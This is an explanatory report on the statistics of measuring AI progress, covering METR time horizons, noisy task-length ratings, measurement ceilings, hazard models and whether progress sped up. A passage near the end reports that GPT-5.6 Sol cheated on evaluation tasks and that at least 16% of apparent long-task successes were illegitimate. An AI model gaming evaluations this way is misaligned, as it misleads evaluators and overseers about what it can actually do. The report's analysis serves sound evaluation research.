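|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (four problems) | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours (two problems) | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The longer problems were rated about right, but people took eight times as long as expected on the easy ones. Measured times therefore rose only fourfold between the two categories, while the ratings rose 31-fold. Since 4^2.5 is close to 31, the ratings grew roughly as the measured times raised to the power of 2.5. Dividing 143 days by 2.5 gives 57 days, fairly close to the 70 the researchers found. Six problems are too few for a precise exponent, but they suggest poor ratings could explain most of the difference between the two trends.

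### When the exponent varies with task length

The formula with a single exponent is only an approximation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this adds 5 minutes to every task, a true rise from 5 minutes to 1 hour (3.6 doublings) is measured as a rise from 10 to 65 minutes (2.7 doublings). The extra 5 minutes hardly matters once tasks take several hours, so steady progress would appear to speed up as agents moved on to longer tasks.

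METR also times its shortest tasks differently. Its own employees complete them in a web app that excludes the time spent reading general instructions. The timing method therefore changes at a task length of about one minute, and Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in AI success rates between the two groups of tasks. The early part of the trend, from GPT-2 and GPT-3, depends mainly on the shorter tasks.

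METR's formula assumes that every doubling in a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and fitted it to 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. It predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's model did.

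A tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose time horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The new curve moved some of their estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

The general trend held in this test. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI system from its results on all the tasks, without converting the score to human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996). So METR's line seems to track ability well, even where its values in minutes are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

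### Noise in the longest tasks

In its March 2026 analysis, METR also estimated the random error in task lengths. It compared successful attempts at the same task with one another, and expert estimates with human times on tasks that had both. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging reduces the error, so 80% of ratings based on four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.6.

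Random errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the highest ratings. Suppose a test has 100 tasks that take 4 hours and ten that take 16, and that one rating in ten is four times too high while the rest are correct. Ten of the 4-hour tasks and nine of the 16-hour tasks will then be rated 16 hours. More than half of the tasks with that rating really take 4 hours, and an agent that can complete them will seem to have a longer time horizon than it does.

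METR tried to remove this effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise to the ratings because analysts can't remove the existing errors directly. METR created 200 altered datasets at each of several noise levels, recalculated the time horizons, and fitted a curve to show how they changed as noise increased. It then extended the curve backwards to estimate the time horizons without noise.

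The correction lowered Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, because their time horizons were further from the lengths of the longest tasks. A simpler check, which capped all ratings at 8 hours, reduced recent models' time horizons by 10% to 15%.

The size of the SIMEX correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase. METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%. The correction also depends on the curve used. When METR gave all agents the same slope, which had predicted unseen results better, the time horizon was lower before correction, and the correction reduced it by only 6%. After correction, the two methods gave almost the same estimate,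 just under 8 hours.

A 36% correction hardly changes the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled about 14.4 times between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). The correction removes about 0.65 of a doubling, which would lengthen the average doubling time by less than 5%. The same correction matters far more over a short period. If the leading time horizon rose from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year, it would have doubled every 4 months. Reducing only the last value by 36% would raise the doubling time to 5.1 months.

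In its original study, METR expected the time ratings for the longest tasks to be too low because they left out failed human attempts. In its March 2026 analysis, METR expected them to be too high because of noise, and it listed the failed attempts among the things it did not model. Both errors could be present, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### Few long tasks have human timings

The recent part of the trend depends most on the tasks whose lengths are least reliably measured. In the original study, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had estimated lengths instead of human timings, and Nguyen and Fithian report that the share was 29% in the later set of 228. A statistician who works with METR commented under Moss's article that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had been timed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examined 96 tasks with human timings and found none longer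 than 18.5 hours.

Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Suppose the true time horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, doubling every 6 months, and that METR's length estimates for the 1-hour tasks are correct.

| Rating of tasks that really take 4 hours | Measured doubling time |
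|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 months |
| 4 hours | 6 months |
| 8 hours | 4 months |

If the human time estimates for most of the long tasks were off by a factor of two in the same direction, steady progress could look like a sharp acceleration or a slowdown. An error of that size is well within the range METR found for individual estimates, but independent errors would partly cancel.

The usual uncertainty intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human task times. Moss gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time, but warns that it is too narrow because the calculation treats those times as known. Even without that extra uncertainty, steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fitted the data about equally well.

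METR can check an expert's estimate only if somebody later completes the task. The tasks that still rely on estimates include some that people tried and failed to finish, and estimates may be less accurate for these. The finding that 80% of estimates are within 4 times the true length may therefore be too optimistic for the tasks that matter most to the recent trend. Paying people to finish more of the long tasks, and recording how long those who didn't finish worked before they stopped, would show whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

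## What happens to a trend when models outgrow the test?

When AI models outgrow a test, the trend line can flatten because the test no longer measures progress, or jump because the estimates become erratic. METR's time-horizon measurements had both problems in early 2026.

Every test has a measurement ceiling, a level above which it has too few hard tasks to tell models apart. The tasks METR was using in early 2026 were all 30 hours or shorter, so the time horizon of a model that completed most of the longest ones was right-censored. Estimates become less precise well before a model reaches the ceiling.

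| Model | Published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | March 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide intervals to the small number of very long tasks and the difficulty of distinguishing a model that solves nearly all the tasks from a better one. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

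The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside both intervals for Opus 4.6, but the two models may still differ in capability. Both attempted the same tasks, so an error in a task's length tends to move both estimates in the same direction. The difference between the models can therefore be more certain than either time horizon.

In August 2026, METR's chart still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR cites limited capacity as the reason and warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If evaluators skipped models because the test could no longer measure them, the strongest models would be missing from the chart because of their strength, which is a selection effect.

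### A longer test

METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

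A work week is about 40 hours, or 2.5 times the level at which METR's warning began. The old tasks could not have supported a 40-hour estimate because none of them was that long. Longer tasks extend the range a test can measure, but models will outgrow that range too. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a test that can measure up to four times the current horizon will last about seven months.

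The open-ended tasks have the opposite problem, a floor effect. Newsroom America reports that in one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. When every model scores zero on a test, models could improve a great deal without any change in their scores, and the first successes would then look like a sudden jump.

### Three ways to treat a model above the ceiling

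Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, with true time horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. The true doubling time is four months. The test can't measure anything above 16 hours, so the evaluators know only that the last model's time horizon exceeds 16 hours.

An analyst who records the last value as 16 is treating a lower bound as a measurement. The five values in doublings (base-2 logarithms) are then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.8 per release instead of 1. The estimated doubling time is 4 / 0.8 = 5 months instead of 4, so steady progress looks slower than it is.

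Dropping the last model gives the right answer because the other four lie exactly on the trend line. Real models are scattered around the line, so dropping those above a cutoff causes its own bias. Suppose developers release two models in month 12, with time horizons of 11.3 and 22.6 hours, and two in month 16, with 22.6 and 45.3 hours. In each pair, one model is above the true trend and the other is below it by the same factor. Dropping everything above 16 hours removes both models from month 16 but only the better one from month 12. The remaining model from month 12 is below the trend, so it pulls the end of the fitted line down.

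The third treatment is a censored regression, also called a Tobit regression after the economist James Tobin. It uses the fact that a model is above the ceiling without pretending to know its value. Let xᵢ be the release date of model i in months, yᵢ the logarithm of its time horizon to base 2, and cᵢ the logarithm of the ceiling. The trend line is a + b × xᵢ, and models scatter around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each measured model contributes

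(1/σ) × φ((yᵢ − a − b × xᵢ) / σ)

to the likelihood, and each model above the ceiling contributes

1 − Φ((cᵢ − a − b × xᵢ) / σ)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The first term is largest when the line passes close to the measured value. The second is the probability that a model released on that date would be above the ceiling, so it is close to 1 when the line is well above the ceiling. The analyst multiplies all the terms and chooses the a, b and σ that maximize the product. The doubling time is 1/b.

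| Treatment of models above 16 hours | Five models on the trend line | Seven scattered models |
|---|---|---|
| Record them as exactly 16 hours | 5.0 months | 5.3 months |
| Drop them | 4.0 months | 4.7 months |
| Censored regression | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |
| True doubling time | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |

Censored regression comes closest, but it can't reveal what happened above the ceiling. In the five-model example, the line through the first four models already predicts 32 hours for the last one. The result would be the same whether that model's true time horizon were 20 hours or 1,000. Because the method extends the earlier trend, it would miss any speedup or slowdown in progress after the fourth release.

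The method also needs a clear division between measured and censored models, and METR's data don't have one. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which is below the 16-hour limit, but the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. Recording it as exactly 12 hours would overstate the test's precision, and recording it as "above 12 hours" would ignore the evidence that the true value might be lower. Fitting the trend line directly to the results on individual tasks would be safer, because the doubling time would then reflect each model's uncertainty.

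### Why estimates can also be far too high

METR extends the fitted success curve until it falls to 50%, even when that point lies beyond the length of the longest task. A small change in the results can then move the estimate a long way.

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of 1-hour tasks, and the test has ten 16-hour tasks and nothing longer. METR's logistic curve, drawn through these two success rates, gives the following time horizons:

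| 16-hour tasks completed | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8.6 hours |
| 4 of 10 | 11 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 25 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 49 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 189 hours |

If the model's true time horizon is 16 hours, it has a 50% chance of completing each of the ten tasks. It will complete seven or more about one time in six, and the estimate will then be at least three times too high. It is equally likely to complete three or fewer, which would make the estimate about half the true value or less. Good luck therefore causes much larger errors than bad luck, which is why the upper bounds of the published intervals are so high.

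A trend line based on leading models includes a model only if its estimate beats all earlier ones. This can add to overestimation, because estimates that are too high by chance are more likely to qualify. The test's ceiling lowers the end of the line when analysts record lower bounds as exact values, but can raise it when they extrapolate beyond the test's range.

*Estimating GPT 6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* first estimates a time horizon of 150 minutes on tasks that the model must answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). That estimate was probably too high, because the model had saturated ten of the shorter benchmarks and there were few long ones to bring the estimate down. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that the model would fail all of them, reduces it to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes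 to an hour.

That assumption is reasonable for hours-long tasks when the answer is a single token (a word or part of one). It would be much less safe for an agent that can work for days. If evaluators had assumed that Opus 4.6 would fail every task longer than 30 hours, the assumption would have determined much of the result.

### Analysis choices near the ceiling

Different reasonable methods of estimating a model's time horizon give similar answers when the test has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, but their answers diverge when few tasks are longer.

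Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that statisticians use to keep a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The calculation maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²

where β is the steepness of the success curve. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. METR found that this tended to raise the 50% time horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it made the trend look steeper than the data justified. Making the penalty negligible reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models changed less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

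The shape of the curve matters even more. METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and testing how well each curve predicted the results on it. The curve with a single slope for all models did best. The original curve and several others performed about equally well, so the data are of limited use for choosing between them.

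The choice of tasks had the largest effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Using only the private tasks changed most models' 50% time horizons by 5% to 10%, but reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Cheating seems an unlikely explanation. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 does particularly well at this kind of work, scoring 86% to 100% on four tasks where its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 0% to 50%. A handful of tasks that happen to suit one model can add hours to its time horizon.

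These choices can greatly change a short-term growth rate. Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours and notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A rise from 5 to 12 hours in that time implies a doubling time of two months, which would be a dramatic acceleration. If we keep Opus 4.5 at about five hours but use the private-task figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is nearly five months, which would be close to the recent trend.

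In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the leading time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that forecast much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a work week, that revision was right, even though the 12-hour estimate behind it was unreliable.

The long-run trend is much less sensitive. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

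### Reading the success curve as a survival curve

Some researchers have tried to explain why success falls as tasks get longer, partly because a good explanation would make it safer to extend the curve past the ceiling. They treat an agent's fatal mistake like a death and the length of the task, in human time, like age. A success is then right-censored, because the agent reached the end without a fatal mistake and nobody knows how much further it could have gone. After a failure, the analyst knows only that the mistake happened before the end, because METR records whether an agent completed the task but not when it went wrong.

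The simplest such model has a constant hazard, which means that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in 2025. An agent then has a half-life, h, and its chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 1 hour, the agent succeeds at half of 1-hour tasks, a quarter of 2-hour tasks and 6% of 4-hour tasks. METR's average logistic curve gives 23% for the 4-hour tasks, so the two models' predictions differ most for tasks well beyond the time horizon.

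Later analyses used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. Over the course of a task, the hazard falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reviews these results. Fergus Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as it works through a task.

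The shape of the curve affects the estimated time horizon near the test's ceiling. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Its 50% time horizon is 31 hours with a constant hazard, but 48 hours with a Weibull curve and a κ of 0.6.

The choice of curve also matters at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of 1 hour, a constant hazard predicts 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while the same Weibull curve predicts it only up to 3 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method.

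### A falling hazard that isn't there

Zhao shows that a falling success curve can't establish that the hazard declines within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of the tasks at every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent's half-life is 1 hour on the hard tasks and 8 hours on the easy ones.

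| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average success | Hourly loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The last column starts from 100% success at zero hours. The agent's risk of a fatal mistake stays the same throughout each task, but the column makes that risk seem to fall the longer the agent works. This happens because nearly all of the successes at 8 hours come from easy tasks, where the risk was low from the start. Demographers have long known this problem from mortality data, in which frail people die first and leave a hardier group behind.

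Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's kind could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, as long as its slope, β, is no more than about 0.69. METR's curves have an average slope of about 0.6, so they meet that condition. Such a curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, as it might if small errors built up. A Weibull fit with a κ of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is 0.6 or higher. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't reveal how the hazard changes within tasks.

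METR's data show large differences between tasks of similar length. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### What repeated runs can identify

Running an agent several times on each task shows how much the tasks vary in difficulty, which the average success rate does not. In the example, the agent completes 55% of 2-hour tasks, and two runs on the same task would both succeed 38% of the time. If all of these tasks were equally difficult, that figure would be 30% (0.55 × 0.55). It is higher because the agent tends to succeed twice on easy tasks and fail twice on hard ones.

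That 38% is also the success rate for a single run on a 4-hour task. This is no accident, because with a constant hazard, surviving two separate 2-hour runs is exactly as hard as surviving one 4-hour run. Zhao generalises the rule. If every task has a Weibull hazard with shape k, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, then

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

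If the hazard is constant, k is 1 and the equivalent single task is twice as long. The equivalent task is 1.41 times as long if the hazard rises within tasks and k is 2, and more than twice as long if the hazard falls. An analyst can therefore estimate k by comparing the two curves, provided the runs are independent once the task is fixed.

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's results and found no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. For some leading models, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the older release, this held for all five leading models when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer one, it held for three of the five models with enough data. The pattern disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer release when Zhao used only tasks with human timings, so the evidence for a rising hazard depends partly on estimated task lengths.

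The interpretation also assumes, and METR's data can't verify, that the first hour of an 8-hour task is as hard for the agent as a 1-hour task made up of the same steps. If longer tasks are harder from the start, for example because they come with more material to read, repeated runs will make the hazard appear to rise within tasks when it doesn't.

Zhao tested the assumption by having a small open model, Qwen3-8B, carry out chains of simple calculations in order. Each chain came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments, one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, gave the same result. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect.

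The calculations are far simpler than METR's tasks, so the effect may be a different size in those tasks. But evaluators could test for it in their own data with little extra effort. They would need to record whether each run was still on track at a fixed point, and to build short and long versions of some tasks that begin with the same steps.

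## Has AI progress sped up, or have the tests and the models tested changed?

AI models have very probably improved faster on coding and mathematics tests since 2024 than before. A change of tasks explains only part of the speed-up in METR's time-horizon chart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also bends upwards in 2024. Either line could bend without faster progress if the tasks changed, if designers chose tasks because models failed them, if the charts showed only the best models, or if analysts picked the break date after looking at the data.

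### Two series that bend in 2024

The popular version of the speed-up claim is that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* bases the faster rate on two METR trends, in which time horizons doubled every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for models released in 2025 alone. METR had raised the possibility of a speed-up in its original study, but based on only six models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate as of October 2026, a doubling every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158), or growth of about sevenfold a year.

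Epoch AI's index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, which lets it compare models that took different tests. For a similar index built only from mathematics questions, it used the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where p is the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly, and a sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. On the ECI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

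Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted its trend to only the 17 that set a new record. In September 2026, Epoch repeated the analysis with newer data, this time fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to other models.

| Series | Slower pace | Faster pace | Break |
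|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) | 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) | April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) |
| ECI, data to August 2026 | 6 points a year for non-reasoning models | 14 points a year for reasoning models | September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out |
| METR time horizons | Doubling every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025 | Doubling every 129 days since 2023 | October 2024, by Epoch's estimate |

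Epoch's best guess for the first row is that progress became 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. For METR's series, it estimated that progress became 1.4 times as fast.

### New tasks in January 2026

The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In January 2026, METR removed some flawed tasks and added longer ones, which raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 as a result. The estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

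Analysts can connect results from two sets of tasks through models that attempted both, which is called linking. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months:

| Model | Time horizon on old tasks | Time horizon on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | Not tested |
| B | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| C | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| D | Not tested | 6 hours |

B and C had time horizons 1.5 times as long on the new tasks as on the old ones, so D's 6 hours on the new tasks corresponds to 4 hours on the old scale. On that scale, the doubling time is still 6 months. Plotting D's 6 hours alongside the old results for A, B and C would make time horizons appear to triple in the last six months and the doubling time appear to fall from 6 months to 3.8.

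Linking fails if the ratio varies between models. If B had scored 1 hour on the new tasks and C had scored 3 hours, the two sets of tasks would give different growth rates, and no single conversion factor could reconcile them.

METR's data look more like this second case. Opus 4.5 gained only 11%, equivalent to less than three weeks of progress, so it alone can't explain the change in the trend. The rest must come from larger shifts in other models' results or from METR including different models. METR at least avoided joining old results to new ones. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives results on the new tasks for 20 models, going back to the first version of GPT-4.

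The change of tasks accounts for about half of the apparent speed-up in the published doubling times. On the old tasks, the doubling time fell from 207 days to 165, which makes growth 25% faster. Changing the tasks lowers it further, to 131 days, which makes growth 58% faster than at 207. On a log scale, the first increase is about half of the second. This comparison probably understates the speed-up on the old tasks, because the 207-day average already includes models from 2023 and 2024.

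Epoch's copy of METR's original results allows a check using the same tasks throughout. The last two columns give the average score on those tasks.

| Leading models compared | Time horizon | Doubling time | Average score | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 6.5 months | 16% to 36% | 7 points |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 5.4 to 30 minutes | 7.8 months | 36% to 53% | 11 points |
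| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 30 minutes to 4.8 hours | 4.0 months | 53% to 75% | 20 points |

The speed-up also appears on the old tasks, so the new tasks can't have created all of it. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. If the table ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5, the last doubling time would be 5.3 months.

The ECI relies on linking throughout, because few older models have been tested on the newest benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 50% and B 73% on an easy benchmark, while B scores 27% and C 50% on a hard one. With a = 1, the formula puts B one unit above A and C one unit above B. C is then two units above A, although they share no benchmark. If B's developer had trained it on questions from the easy benchmark, B's lead over A would be too large, and C's lead over A would be too large by the same amount.

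### Tasks that current models fail

People who build a new test usually want it to be hard for the best models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of difficult academic questions, excluded questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were low by construction.

Suppose the makers of a test write 1,000 questions, and the leading model answers 400 correctly. They keep only the 600 it got wrong, so it scores 0%. A rival model also answers 400 of the original 1,000 correctly, but only 280 of those are questions the leading model got right. The rival therefore gets 120 of the remaining 600 right, or 20%. If it comes out a month later, a chart will show a jump from 0% to 20% between two models that did equally well on the original questions.

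METR doesn't filter its tasks this strictly, but it has a similar aim. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one to two years. Kwa added that METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but that selection bias is still possible. If the designers left out 1-hour tasks that current models could already do, the remaining 1-hour tasks would be unusually hard for those models. METR would then underestimate their time horizons, and the next generation would seem to improve more than it had.

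This leap would happen only once. Nobody selected tasks to defeat the later models, so they all benefit equally and the bias can't keep the growth rate high for long. On METR's original tasks, time horizons were still growing quickly in late 2025, 13 months after the estimated break. The January 2026 update shows no obvious sign of the bias either, since Opus 4.5's time horizon went up when METR added tasks. This is weak evidence, because METR may have designed many of the new tasks before Opus 4.5 existed.

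In the ECI, the effect should be spread over time, because researchers constantly release hard new benchmarks and every generation of models is tested on some that were designed to be too hard for it. The index would bend in 2024 only if this kind of selection had changed around then, and Epoch hasn't tested for that in any of its analyses.

### Charts that show only record-setters

Epoch and METR draw their trend lines through record-setting models, and records tend to rise as more companies release models. If models' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 5 models will score, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 will score 1.87 above it. Going from 5 models to 20 therefore raises the record by an average of 0.71 standard deviations.

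Having more models compete does raise the record, but by too little to explain the ECI's bend. In the 20 months after April 2024, the index rose about 12 points more than it would have at the old pace. An increase from 5 competing models to 20 would produce that gain only if the standard deviation of their scores were about 17 points, nearly as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With a more plausible standard deviation of 3 points, the same increase would add about 2 points to the record. The effect also weakens as the number of models grows. Going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64 standard deviations.

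Developers can create the same bias in private. A company that tests 20 versions of a model and publishes only the highest score will look better than an equally good rival that submits one version. Public leaderboards that let companies choose what to submit are the most vulnerable to this bias. METR runs its own tests and keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to select their best scores.

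Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether its selection of record-setting models affected its results. One version of the analysis replaced those models with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set a record. Another drew straight lines between successive records and used daily values, so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more. The main conclusions held in every version.

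Models missing from a chart are harder to correct for. METR's list of models is incomplete. It gives priority to tests that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes picks models out of curiosity. The gaps in 2026 aren't random, because some of the strongest models have become hard to measure. Random gaps would mostly make records appear late, without changing the growth rate.

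OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR couldn't produce a reliable time horizon for it in June 2026 because it cheated on tasks. Metavert reports three results, depending on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Implied growth since Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | None |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | Doubling about every two months |
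| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Doubling about every five weeks |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating also affects models on the chart. In a separate report, METR found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than 8 hours were illegitimate. If cheating has become more common and reviewers miss some of it, recent growth will look faster than it was.

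### A break date chosen from the data

Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for a break in the trend and chose April 2024 because it fit best, not because it had predicted a break then. Any noisy line will bend a little somewhere, so the best of thousands of dates will look more convincing than one chosen in advance.

A changepoint test accounts for the search for the best break date by repeating that search on data without a break. The analyst simulates thousands of series that follow a straight line with realistic scatter, finds the best break in each, and records how much it improves the fit. A break in the real data counts as evidence only if it improves the fit more than the best breaks in the simulated series usually do. Breaks a day apart give almost the same fit, so the 5,000 candidate dates don't amount to 5,000 separate tests.

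Epoch compared the two models with AIC and BIC, which are scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower is better.

| Trend | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet at a break | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The two-line model does modestly better on both scores. It explains 96.5% of the variation in the records, compared with about 94% for a single line, a figure inferred from the scores. Epoch counts the break date as a parameter, which partly allows for having searched for that date.

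By a rough calculation from the same scores, if progress followed a straight line with independent random scatter, a break at a date fixed in advance would improve the fit this much about 0.7% of the time. Choosing the best break between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, the range that Epoch searched, raises that to about 4%. Even this figure is approximate, since records aren't independent and each has to beat the last. The evidence still favours a break, but less strongly than a comparison that ignores the search would suggest.

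Epoch also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the two-line fit had the better AIC in 90% of the samples. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two AI models. It doesn't correct for the search for a breakpoint, because a series that bends by chance will usually still bend when resampled.

Data that arrived after the analysis provide a better test, because nobody could have chosen the April 2024 break to fit them. On Epoch's updated scale, the record rose from 155.1 in mid-December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model had beaten that record by mid-August, and measuring to that date gives 11 points a year. Both rates are faster than the old pace of 8.3 points a year.

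The *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* report made a similar check on older data. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress changed pace suddenly or gradually. Separating reasoning models from the others also benefits from hindsight, since Epoch already knew that reasoning models had done well.

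### When the speed-up began

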